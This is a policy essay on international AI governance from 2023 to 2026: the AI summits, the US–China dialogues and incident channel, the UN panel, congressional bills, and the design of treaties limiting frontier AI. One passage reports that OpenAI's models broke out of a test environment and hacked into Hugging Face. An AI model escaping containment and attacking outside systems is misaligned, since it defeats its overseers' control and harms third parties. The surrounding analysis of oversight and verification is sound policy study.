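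The Helms–Biden law set out what the UN had to do and what it would get in return. The current administration has made demands but given no public reason for the size or timing of its payments, so the UN cannot be sure that further reform will bring in more money. This pressure therefore gives the UN less incentive to reform, but does the same damage while it lasts.

The funding cuts have probably done little so far to make a nuclear war more likely, but they would leave the UN less able to feed and shelter people after one. The Security Council can meet during a nuclear crisis on very little money, and when it fails to act, the reason is usually a veto. The deepest cuts have been to peacekeeping and relief. The World Food Programme, for instance, has closed its bureau for southern Africa.

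## International work on AI from 2023 to 2026

The second Trump administration wants the UN to do less in general, and it wants no international body to govern AI. Several forums on AI were already running when it took office in January 2025, and in most of them the United States became less willing to support common rules than it had been under Joe Biden. But in 2026 Trump restarted talks on AI with China, America's closest rival in the technology, after a lapse of more than a year.

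### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments signed a joint statement at each of the four AI summits:

| Summit | Main content of the statement | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | The most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Governments will work on thresholds for severe risks | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
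| Paris, February 2025 | AI should be open, inclusive and sustainable | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation, much of it on spreading AI's benefits | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The Paris summit took place three weeks after Trump's inauguration. Vice President JD Vance said there that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and warned that heavy regulation could kill a young industry. The United States did not sign the summit's declaration. Britain also refused, but because its government thought the text was too vague about global governance and too weak on national security.

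Kamala Harris, who had represented the United States at the Bletchley summit, would probably have signed the Paris summit's statement if she had won the election. But the summits would have moved away from safety under either president. France had chosen the wider agenda before the American election, and the statement contained little about catastrophic risk.

A year later, the Trump administration and more than 80 other governments signed the statement from the New Delhi summit. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected global governance of AI there. The administration seems willing to sign a statement on AI as long as it gives nobody authority over American companies.

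Companies also made promises at these meetings. In Seoul, sixteen of them, including China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. An American election does not cancel these promises, but companies that break them risk only their reputations.

### The safety institutes under new names

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to new models before release. That November, two weeks after Trump won the election, the institute hosted the first meeting of an international network of ten such bodies.

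On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center's new tasks included looking for security risks in foreign AI and opposing burdensome foreign rules on American technology.

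The center's testing continued under Trump. The center had agreements with two developers under Biden and now has five. It also stayed in the international network, which in December 2025 dropped the word "safety" from its name and made Britain its coordinator. But the legal duty to report ended, and the United States lost its leadership of the network. A Harris administration would probably have kept both.

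In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes them as placing AI safety firmly within national security, with evaluations of frontier models and close cooperation with companies. The administration had scrapped Biden's scheme seventeen months earlier and now had a voluntary one of its own.

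### The General Assembly and the scientific panel

The American reversal was clearer at the UN. In March 2024 the Biden administration drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it, and it passed without a vote. That July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI. In September the Assembly agreed, with American support, to work towards a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments.

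When the UN General Assembly formally created both bodies in August 2025, the Trump administration did not force a vote, but it soon came to oppose them. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

No state has a veto in the Assembly, so this opposition could not stop the panel. It could still make the panel less useful, since American companies hold much of the information about frontier models that the scientists would want.

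Some of those companies want more international oversight than their government does. On 23 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei briefed the Security Council at a session organised by France. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would next build ways to verify each other's promises, and then a global alert system (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Clément Delangue, who runs the AI platform Hugging Face, told the same meeting that the bigger danger was a few companies and countries controlling the technology. Rich companies can meet strict testing rules most easily, so the large developers' support for such rules is partly self-interested.

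The day before, Trump had told the Assembly that international control of AI was a "globalist scheme" that his country "totally rejects", as Kovac reports in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (2026). He argued that AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution, that whoever mastered it first would win, and that the people warning about it had been wrong about climate change. The last point is weak, because the scientific evidence for man-made warming is strong and has no bearing on AI. The worry about stifling growth is more serious. A badly designed global regime could delay useful medicines and software for years, and authoritarian governments would have a say in running it.

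Trump rejected international control in the speech, but he also said that "we have to be careful", which left room for other kinds of caution. Kratsios was more specific a few days later, saying that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The administration has also asked the G20, which the United States hosts in 2026, not to govern AI.

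### Coalitions without Washington

Other governments have tried to go ahead without the United States. Just before the Assembly met in September 2026, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Roytburg notes in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026) that most were European. Neither the United States nor China joined them.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

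The Paris Call partly bypasses the American government, because American companies can sign it even though their government won't. It also depends on French politics, since Emmanuel Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term in 2027 and his successor may have little interest in a declaration so closely associated with him.

China has built its own coalition, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and has no major Western democracy among its 29 founding countries. According to Roytburg, Beijing presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI and avoid depending on a few American firms. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Many poorer countries share this fear, and American restrictions on chip exports give them a reason for it.

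China was already seeking to lead on AI governance in October 2023, when Biden was president, so Trump's return did not create that ambition. His return probably made it easier for China to recruit supporters, because the United States now opposes the UN's work on AI and China can present itself as the large power that still takes part.

In November 2026, António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His successor will have to persuade the US government to support it.

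### Military AI and autonomous weapons

Governments also meet to discuss AI in war. At a conference in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China endorsed a call for responsible military use of AI. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed document and China did not. At the third meeting, in Spain in February 2026, neither country signed, and only about 35 of the 85 countries present did.

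The UN General Assembly votes each year on resolutions about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. The United States supported the resolutions in 2023 and 2024 but opposed the one in 2025.

In November 2026, an arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after thirteen years of discussion. The conference works by consensus, so the United States and Russia could each have blocked the decision. Experts have two years to draft the rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments left open whether the rules would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

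The Biden administration also preferred a non-binding approach. In 2023 it launched a political declaration on military AI that more than fifty countries eventually endorsed, but did not support a treaty on autonomous weapons. The change of administration affected America's votes and tone more than its view of what the rules should be.

### Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons

In November 2023 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*, reported that American officials wanted to compare how the two sides defined "risk" and "safety" and expected no joint statement. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say that the meeting stalled. They want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical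 experts.

Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, attributes the commitment to the Geneva talks.

The Lima statement rules out only letting a machine decide to launch, which neither country was openly planning to do. AI could still filter satellite warnings or suggest targets, and a president with ten minutes to decide might rely heavily on its advice. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He proposes detailed risk assessments and "red lines" instead, and would bring in Britain, France and Russia.

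The statement also has no verification system, and one would be very hard to design. An inspector could examine a missile silo but could hardly confirm that no software anywhere in the chain of command would act alone. Both sides still have a strong interest in keeping the promise, because a leader who gives up the launch decision to software loses power as well as safety. A change of government is therefore less of a threat to this promise than to a burdensome limit on weapons.

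Biden made the statement eleven days after Trump won the election. A second round of talks was due, but it never reached the agenda after the inauguration, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025 but did not revive the talks.

### Trump and Xi in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

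The talks resumed through three summits in 2026. Trump visited Beijing in May, Xi visited Washington in September, and they met again in Shenzhen in November. The two governments described the results differently each time:

| Summit | The American account | The Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors | An agreement to launch a government dialogue, with no agenda given |
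| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for SI incidents; both leaders adopt the new term | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents; no mention of a new term |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans must take part in military decisions made with AI | AI must always stay under human control; no mention of military decisions |

*Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026) sets out what each government announced after the May summit in Beijing. The lists include aircraft, beef and the Strait of Hormuz, but not AI, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the planned AI talks one of the summit's three most important achievements. China's foreign ministry confirmed the new dialogue a few days after these announcements.

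Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. In early September two sources told Reuters that a meeting would take place in the middle of the month (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). A White House official then denied that a meeting was planned, according to GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*. Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's visit, and China's commerce ministry described this as the first dialogue on AI. At the meeting the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

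That was the same week as Trump's speech to the UN. Two days after the speech, on the morning of his summit with Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The White House then announced the dialogue and the incident channel.

Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. A government whose secret military model escaped would have good reasons to say nothing. Even so, the channel could help in a case that worries Xiao, in which one country's AI system malfunctions and the other country mistakes the result for an attack. A quick denial over a trusted line would have some value, even from a rival.

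China's September list also includes an agreement between the Chinese and US militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites analysts who saw no major breakthrough in Washington but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

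### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The two accounts differ most on the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November. Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, as a ban on autonomous action in "major" military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

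The version covering "any military decisions" would include a drone choosing its target or a ship's gun shooting down a missile, and would conflict with weapons both countries already have. The version covering "major" operations might include little more than starting a war.

China's official account contains neither. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump asks for cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement from the talks. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said the two sides had agreed on the need for some "joint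 guardrails" but gave no details.

China may have agreed privately and preferred not to publish the agreement, or Bessent may have made Xi's general words sound more specific. Xi has talked about human control of AI for years, so Bessent would have needed to exaggerate only a little. The promise made in Lima was narrower than the one Bessent described, but both governments put it in writing. Xi or a future American president would find it easier to disregard any promise made in Shenzhen than the one made in Lima.

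There is also little record of the promised dialogue. Its next exchange was due by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) suggested that this meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the dialogue's first scheduled session was part of a meeting that also covered tariffs and Taiwan. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

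### Why Washington went back to the talks

Trump's return to office explains only part of the gap in the talks with China, because eight months had already passed between the Geneva meeting and his inauguration without a second round. A Harris administration would probably have held one in 2025, so the change of government may have delayed the talks by over a year. It is harder to explain why an administration so hostile to global rules returned to the talks. A good explanation has to account for why it did so in May 2026 and why it chose to work with China rather than the UN.

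**More capable AI** fits both best. Before the Beijing summit, Bessent spoke of "a step change in the power of one large language model". Researchers at Fudan University link the mood that spring to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose security evaluations had made regulators and banks in America and Europe more afraid of AI-assisted cyberattacks. As Treasury secretary, Bessent had reason to care about attacks on banks. China was also the most important partner. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. If criminals can download a Chinese model that is nearly as good, controls on American models alone will not keep the technology from them.

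The common interest predated the talks, however. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues, 2025) identified common ground between the two countries in May 2025, when no official talks were taking place. The change by 2026 seems to have been that leaders saw the risks as more urgent.

AI incidents came too late to restart the talks. The most alarming one cannot have caused the May agreement because it became public only in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Delangue told the Security Council that his staff tried to defend themselves with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests, so they used an open Chinese one. The episode may well have influenced the design of the incident channel, which the United States proposed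 two months later.

**Public alarm** as an explanation has the same timing problem, since alarm rose most sharply in September. Trump was also telling voters that the danger was a "hoax" and that the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a high IQ. If he had been bargaining with China to calm the public, he would have had good reason to advertise it before the midterms, but he left most of the talking to Bessent.

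The two governments were already meeting to prolong a tariff truce, and Bessent and He ran those talks as well, so adding AI to the agenda took little extra effort. There is little sign that the two sides exchanged cooperation on AI safety for access to chips. Around the May summit, the Commerce Department approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, to about ten Chinese companies, but by Bessent's account the Chinese placed few orders. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the department tightened the rules again and restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The AI talks went ahead anyway. If China had agreed to them in exchange for chips, it would probably have stopped them.

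**Personal diplomacy** helped but was not enough. Trump and Xi already knew each other well when they met in October 2025, yet no AI dialogue followed. Three summits in seven months gave officials deadlines, and the leaders' warmth may have protected the talks from other disputes. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists several American moves against China around the time of the May visit, which went ahead anyway. They included sanctions on firms accused of helping Iran and a memo accusing Chinese companies of stealing frontier AI on an "industrial scale".

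A change of officials also helped. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, gave up that post in March 2026, and Bessent, who was already negotiating with Beijing every few weeks, became the main American voice on AI talks with China. This change happened without an election.

The two sides disagree about who needed the talks more. Bessent says that America can discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) say that Washington asked for talks because it feared losing that lead. Both accounts depend on China being close behind. If China had no frontier models, it would have had little to offer, and America, facing no serious rival, could have refused to talk.

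The pattern fits the model by Buisseret and Bernhardt, in which political turnover does less damage to agreements that each side can end immediately. A dialogue is easy to begin or leave. Brookings quotes a participant in the unofficial US–China talks on AI who says they rest on "mutual interest", not trust. Trump has shown that a government opposed to global rules will bargain with a rival on these terms, but not that it would accept inspections or a limit on its own AI models.

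### How China changed under one leader

China's positions have also shifted, and a change of leader cannot explain this because Xi has been in power throughout. China signed at Bletchley in 2023 but not in Seoul in 2024. It endorsed the text of the military AI conference in The Hague but not those of the next two. In July 2024 it broke off nuclear arms talks over Taiwan, and four months later it accepted the Lima statement.

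Safety has become more prominent in Xi's speeches. According to Xiao, he devoted one of the four parts of his July 2026 address at the Shanghai AI conference to safety. He called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The leaders of Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Z.ai have begun to speak publicly about artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. The simplest explanation for the change is probably that China now has models that could cause serious accidents.

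Beijing has been less clear about what it wants from Washington. Xiao, who works at a Beijing university and supports the dialogue, points out that her government has not published an agenda or specific goals, which lets the United States shape most of the proposals. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, says China would not accept a deal in which it was "folded passively" into reviews that the United States alone designed.

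Distrust has grown on both sides. A Chinese national database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. The Trump administration restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots, and Bessent raised the idea of sanctioning Chinese AI firms. None of these steps required a change of government, and any one could have ended the talks.

A Wall Street Journal report in To Vima (2026) describes China's talk of "strategic stability" as Xi's way of making American policy more predictable under Trump and after him. A vague framework may suit this purpose better than a precise agreement, since a new president could keep the phrase while changing the policy.

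### New governments in Britain and South Korea

Changes of government in other AI powers have altered much less. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government hosted the Bletchley summit and founded Britain's AI Safety Institute. Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute and its testing work. It changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. Labour had been in office for seven months and Trump for less than four weeks, so the American election may have influenced the new name more than the British one did.

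Labour had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but a year after the election it had not introduced a bill. Ministers did not want to deter investment or antagonise the US government, and a Conservative government would have faced the same pressures.

South Korea's plans for an AI law survived a turbulent change of government. President Yoon Suk Yeol hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024 and declared martial law that December. In the weeks after the martial law crisis, parliament passed a broad law on AI. Yoon lost his office in April 2025, and his opponent Lee Jae-myung won the election that June. The law took effect on schedule under Lee in January 2026.

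Leeds and Mattes found that democracies usually keep to their foreign policies when a new supporting coalition takes over. Britain and South Korea fit this pattern better than the United States does, perhaps because Biden acted mostly by executive order, which left Trump little legislation to repeal. It probably also matters that the leading companies are American, so the United States restrains its own firms when it signs a declaration on frontier AI, whereas Britain restrains mainly foreign ones.

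### The midterms and the bills in Congress

Trump's party lost control of Congress in the midterm elections of November 2026, and the new members take their seats in January 2027. The result does not directly change the positions described above, because the president still instructs American diplomats, decides what to sign at summits and runs the dialogue with China. But Congress can change what American law requires of developers, and it controls funding for testing.

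Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws. They differ in how far they go:

| Proposal | Distinctive features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
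| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, and power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Trahan and Schiff are Democrats, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Trump can veto any of these bills, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses, which looks unachievable with so little Republican support so far. A serious incident could quickly change the number of supporters. Congress could also attach a weaker version of a bill to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto.

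Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, its timing would limit its effect. Most of its measures would start only 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in the spring of 2027, they would begin in the autumn of 2028, just before the next presidential election, and would be carried out mostly under Trump's successor.

Such a law could still matter abroad because officials with a legal right to test models would no longer need the developers' consent. They would have findings to report through the incident channel and something to offer in negotiations. A new president can revoke an executive order in a day, as Trump did in 2025, but only Congress can repeal a law. Foreign governments would therefore have better reason to expect American testing to continue, whoever won the next election.

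The new regulator would answer to the president, though, and a president hostile to it could leave it short of staff or have it approve everything. Schiff's bill requires approval before release, but the official who gives that approval might not be strict.

Congress could also make bargaining with China harder. Members of both parties want tighter controls on technology exports. Before the May summit, a House committee advanced the MATCH Act, which would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Loosening chip controls was one of Xi's main requests in September. If Congress wrote the controls into law, Trump and his successor could no longer offer or withdraw that concession at will. Supporters of the controls would accept that loss because they think slowing China down does more for safety than talking to it.

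## Legal form, exit terms and whether agreements last

A law passed by Congress can protect a policy from the next president. Governments can also try to protect an international agreement when they draft it, by choosing its legal form, how long it lasts and what a party has to do to leave.

### Do treaties outlast executive agreements?

American lawyers have argued since the 1940s about whether the United States still needs treaties, given that executive agreements are much easier to make. Barack Obama's administration made 524 executive agreements in its first term, while the Senate approved only 19 treaties during his whole presidency. If both kinds of agreement last equally long, presidents have little reason to seek the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires.

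Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) uses the State Department's annual list of agreements in force to test this. It applies survival analysis to estimate the chance that an agreement still on the list will drop off it in a given year. An earlier version of the paper covers 7,966 treaties and executive agreements from 1982 to 2012.

Treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements. The difference remained after Nyarko controlled for the president, the subject, the partner country and how far Democrats and Republicans shared control of government. Nyarko's explanation is that winning over the Senate takes political effort, and presidents are more likely to make that effort for promises they take seriously.

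Presidents may choose the treaty form for agreements that already have broad support and would have lasted in any legal form. Nyarko's controls can't rule this out, because no dataset records how committed each side was when it signed. Legal form still helps forecast whether an agreement will survive. It is much less useful to a president with a contested deal, who can't get the votes to make it a treaty, as Obama could not with the Iran deal.

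In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) raises another objection, that Nyarko did not account for how long the parties meant each agreement to last. The 1991 START treaty left the list after it expired on schedule in 2009, and Nyarko's method treats this like any other ending. Koremenos compares a planned ending to a patient no longer going to hospital because a broken limb has healed, which nobody calls a failure. In her data on 76 agreements involving the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a planned end date. Some also form a series, such as the four food-aid agreements that the United States and Taiwan made in about a decade. The goods and quantities changed each time, and cooperation continued even as individual agreements ended.

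Some lawyers expect the reverse of Nyarko's result. Oona Hathaway, whom Nyarko cites, argues that a president would find it harder to leave an executive agreement that Congress has authorised than to leave a treaty. The arms control record gives little reason to rely on the treaty form, since the Senate approved the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties and presidents withdrew the United States from all three.

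### Why states leave themselves a way out

Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), she reports that 70% let a party withdraw and 19% have an escape clause, which lets a party set aside some of its duties without leaving. Only 13 have no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no end date. She notes in *(Re)discovering the continent* that most agreements have a fixed term, including more than 80% of the economic ones.

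A short commitment can be more believable than a permanent one. When governments negotiated export quotas for coffee in 1962, Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted flexibility. A fixed term gave both sides an agreement they could accept for a few years. Later agreements changed the quotas, and by 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%. Koremenos argues that fixed terms suit any subject where unforeseen events could change who gains from cooperation, and AI is surely such a subject.

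*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) compares exit clauses to insurance. States are more willing to join an agreement, and to accept demanding terms, if they can leave when it turns out badly. But if leaving is too easy, they may leave as soon as complying becomes inconvenient, and partners who expect this will put less effort into complying themselves. If leaving is too hard, some states will refuse to join, and others will break the rules when complying becomes too burdensome.

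Some invented numbers show why a middle course may be best:

| Exit terms | Chance that states sign | Chance that a signed deal survives the next change of government | Chance of having a deal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month's notice | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| One year's notice | 65% | 70% | About 46% |
| No right to leave | 30% | 90% | 27% |

Nobody knows the real figures for an AI agreement, but a drafter who looks only at survival would choose the worst of the three.

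Treaty withdrawals are uncommon but not extraordinary. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 had a member withdraw. The count weights a minor shipping convention the same as an arms treaty, so it is of little use for estimating the risk to any particular agreement.

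Leaving out an exit clause does not reliably keep states in a treaty. International law presumes, with exceptions, that a party can't withdraw from a treaty that has no such clause. Indonesia left the UN in 1965 anyway, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the years after the Second World War. All of them came back within a few years, and the organisations agreed to treat their absence as a pause in participation.

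### How the protections work

**Notice periods** give the other parties time to negotiate and domestic opponents time to win office. The Paris climate agreement barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit took effect only in November 2020, and Joe Biden reversed it within months. As with the World Health Organization, the delay protects an agreement best when it is long compared with the leader's remaining time in office. A notice period can also give a government time to change its mind, as North Korea did in 1993 when it suspended its withdrawal from the NPT before the required three months had passed.

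Most arms control treaties also have a **"supreme interests" clause**, which allows a party to leave only if extraordinary events related to the treaty have put those interests at risk. As in the NPT, the departing party alone decides whether this has happened, so Russia could not legally overrule George W. Bush when he withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty. The clause does require a government to give its reasons, which may embarrass a government with a weak case.

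An agreement with a **fixed term and an option to extend** ends unless governments agree to prolong it, while a permanent one continues until a government leaves. New START, for example, expired in 2026 without either side having to withdraw. A hostile government can therefore let a fixed-term agreement end without the bad publicity of a withdrawal. However, states may sign a fixed-term agreement when they would refuse a permanent one. The NPT began with a 25-year term, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely.

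The **automatic return of sanctions** deters cheating by a country that has received relief from them. The Iran deal's snapback procedure brought UN sanctions on Iran back in 2025, but it could not have deterred Washington from leaving the deal in 2018, because the deal had not lifted any sanctions on the United States. An AI agreement would need a different penalty for a major power, such as losing access to chips or equipment that it can't make itself.

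**Domestic legislation** forces a new government to win a vote before it changes policy. In 2017 Britain's Supreme Court ruled that ministers needed an act of Parliament before they could give notice to leave the European Union. Legislation can also lock in a refusal to cooperate, as when Iran's parliament made Hassan Rouhani's government restrict nuclear inspectors in 2021.

American law gives weaker protection against withdrawal, because in practice presidents can leave treaties without Congress. In 2019 Congress required the administration to warn it 120 days before giving notice that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty. The Trump administration gave notice the next year without waiting and argued that the requirement was unconstitutional.

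A **separate budget** protects an organisation from financial trouble elsewhere, as the IAEA's did during the UN's recent cash crisis, but it still depends on any large member that can refuse to pay. Having members pay several years in advance would be safer, although governments rarely want to give up that much control.

### A ban on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human abilities until it is safe to do so, which the researchers expect to take a long time, possibly decades. They set no end date, but suggest lifting the restrictions when several conditions hold, including a years-long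 record of success in making AI systems do what people intend and broad agreement among experts that the methods would work on a superintelligence.

The draft limits the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing |
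| More than 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The upper limit is strict, at about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model from early 2025. The draft sets a separate, smaller limit on further training of existing models. It also restricts research into better training methods, because by one estimate these cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year.

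Verification would start with the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing ones using sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Governments would also interview researchers, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned work.

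An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement. The council would appoint the head of a technical body that handles inspections, and each member could veto that body's decisions. The council's own decisions would need consensus, and its members would pay the whole regular budget.

The main deterrent to leaving is how the members would treat outsiders. They would deny non-members AI chips and the equipment to make them, and could impose sanctions or take further steps to disrupt a project that seemed to be heading for superintelligence. This could work well against a medium-sized country but would work less well against the United States or China, because the coalition depends on both to enforce its rules.

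### A five-year limit on training

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) focuses on how such an agreement should end. Finke assumes a similar limit on computation, with NATO's members and China as parties, and does not design a separate verification system. Finke also assumes that no party could switch off another's AI, so the main reason to comply would be that cheating would damage a country's reputation.

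The agreement would last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

Finke leaves the conditions until later because the available tests all have serious flaws. A date is easy to check, but its arrival is no evidence that AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is a better guide, but governments could argue endlessly over whether there had been enough. A period without accidents under tight limits might be poor evidence of what would happen without those limits. Finke also acknowledges that, with a fixed date, companies expecting the limit to lapse could spend the final years preparing for a rush.

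A party could leave earlier by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice. Finke intends this for cases where a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so members would have time to respond before the outsider could use one. Basing the notice period on construction time is sensible if the threat comes from outside, but less suitable if the threat is a new government in a member country, since a new president could withdraw by the first summer of a four-year term. Most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had a longer notice period.

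Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But that treaty allowed any party to end it after about 14 years, with two years' notice and no explanation, and Japan did so.

### What a hostile successor could do

Suppose one of these agreements is in force when Americans elect a president who campaigned against it. The table assumes that the president wants to act lawfully and that Congress has passed a law making the limits binding on American companies.

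| | The superintelligence ban | The five-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| In a day | Veto the technical body's decisions and refuse consensus on the council | Give notice of withdrawal |
| Within six months | Let any emergency tightening of the rules lapse after 30 days, and block the next budget if it comes due | Be legally out after four months |
| Only with Congress | Repeal the law that limits American companies | Repeal the law that limits American companies |

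The ban's vetoes would prevent a hostile president from raising the training limit without China's agreement, but they would also let the president stop the council from lowering it. If the restrictions on research failed and training methods kept improving at the estimated rate, then after four years a model trained at the limit could match one that would have needed 81 times as much computation at the start. The agreement would still be in force with the same limit, but it would restrict far less.

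The president might also be able to prevent some inspections. The draft has the council approve challenge inspections, which are visits to places where one party suspects another of cheating. If approval needs consensus, the United States or China could block inspections of its own sites. Both could still use their own intelligence, but satellites can't see what a chip is computing.

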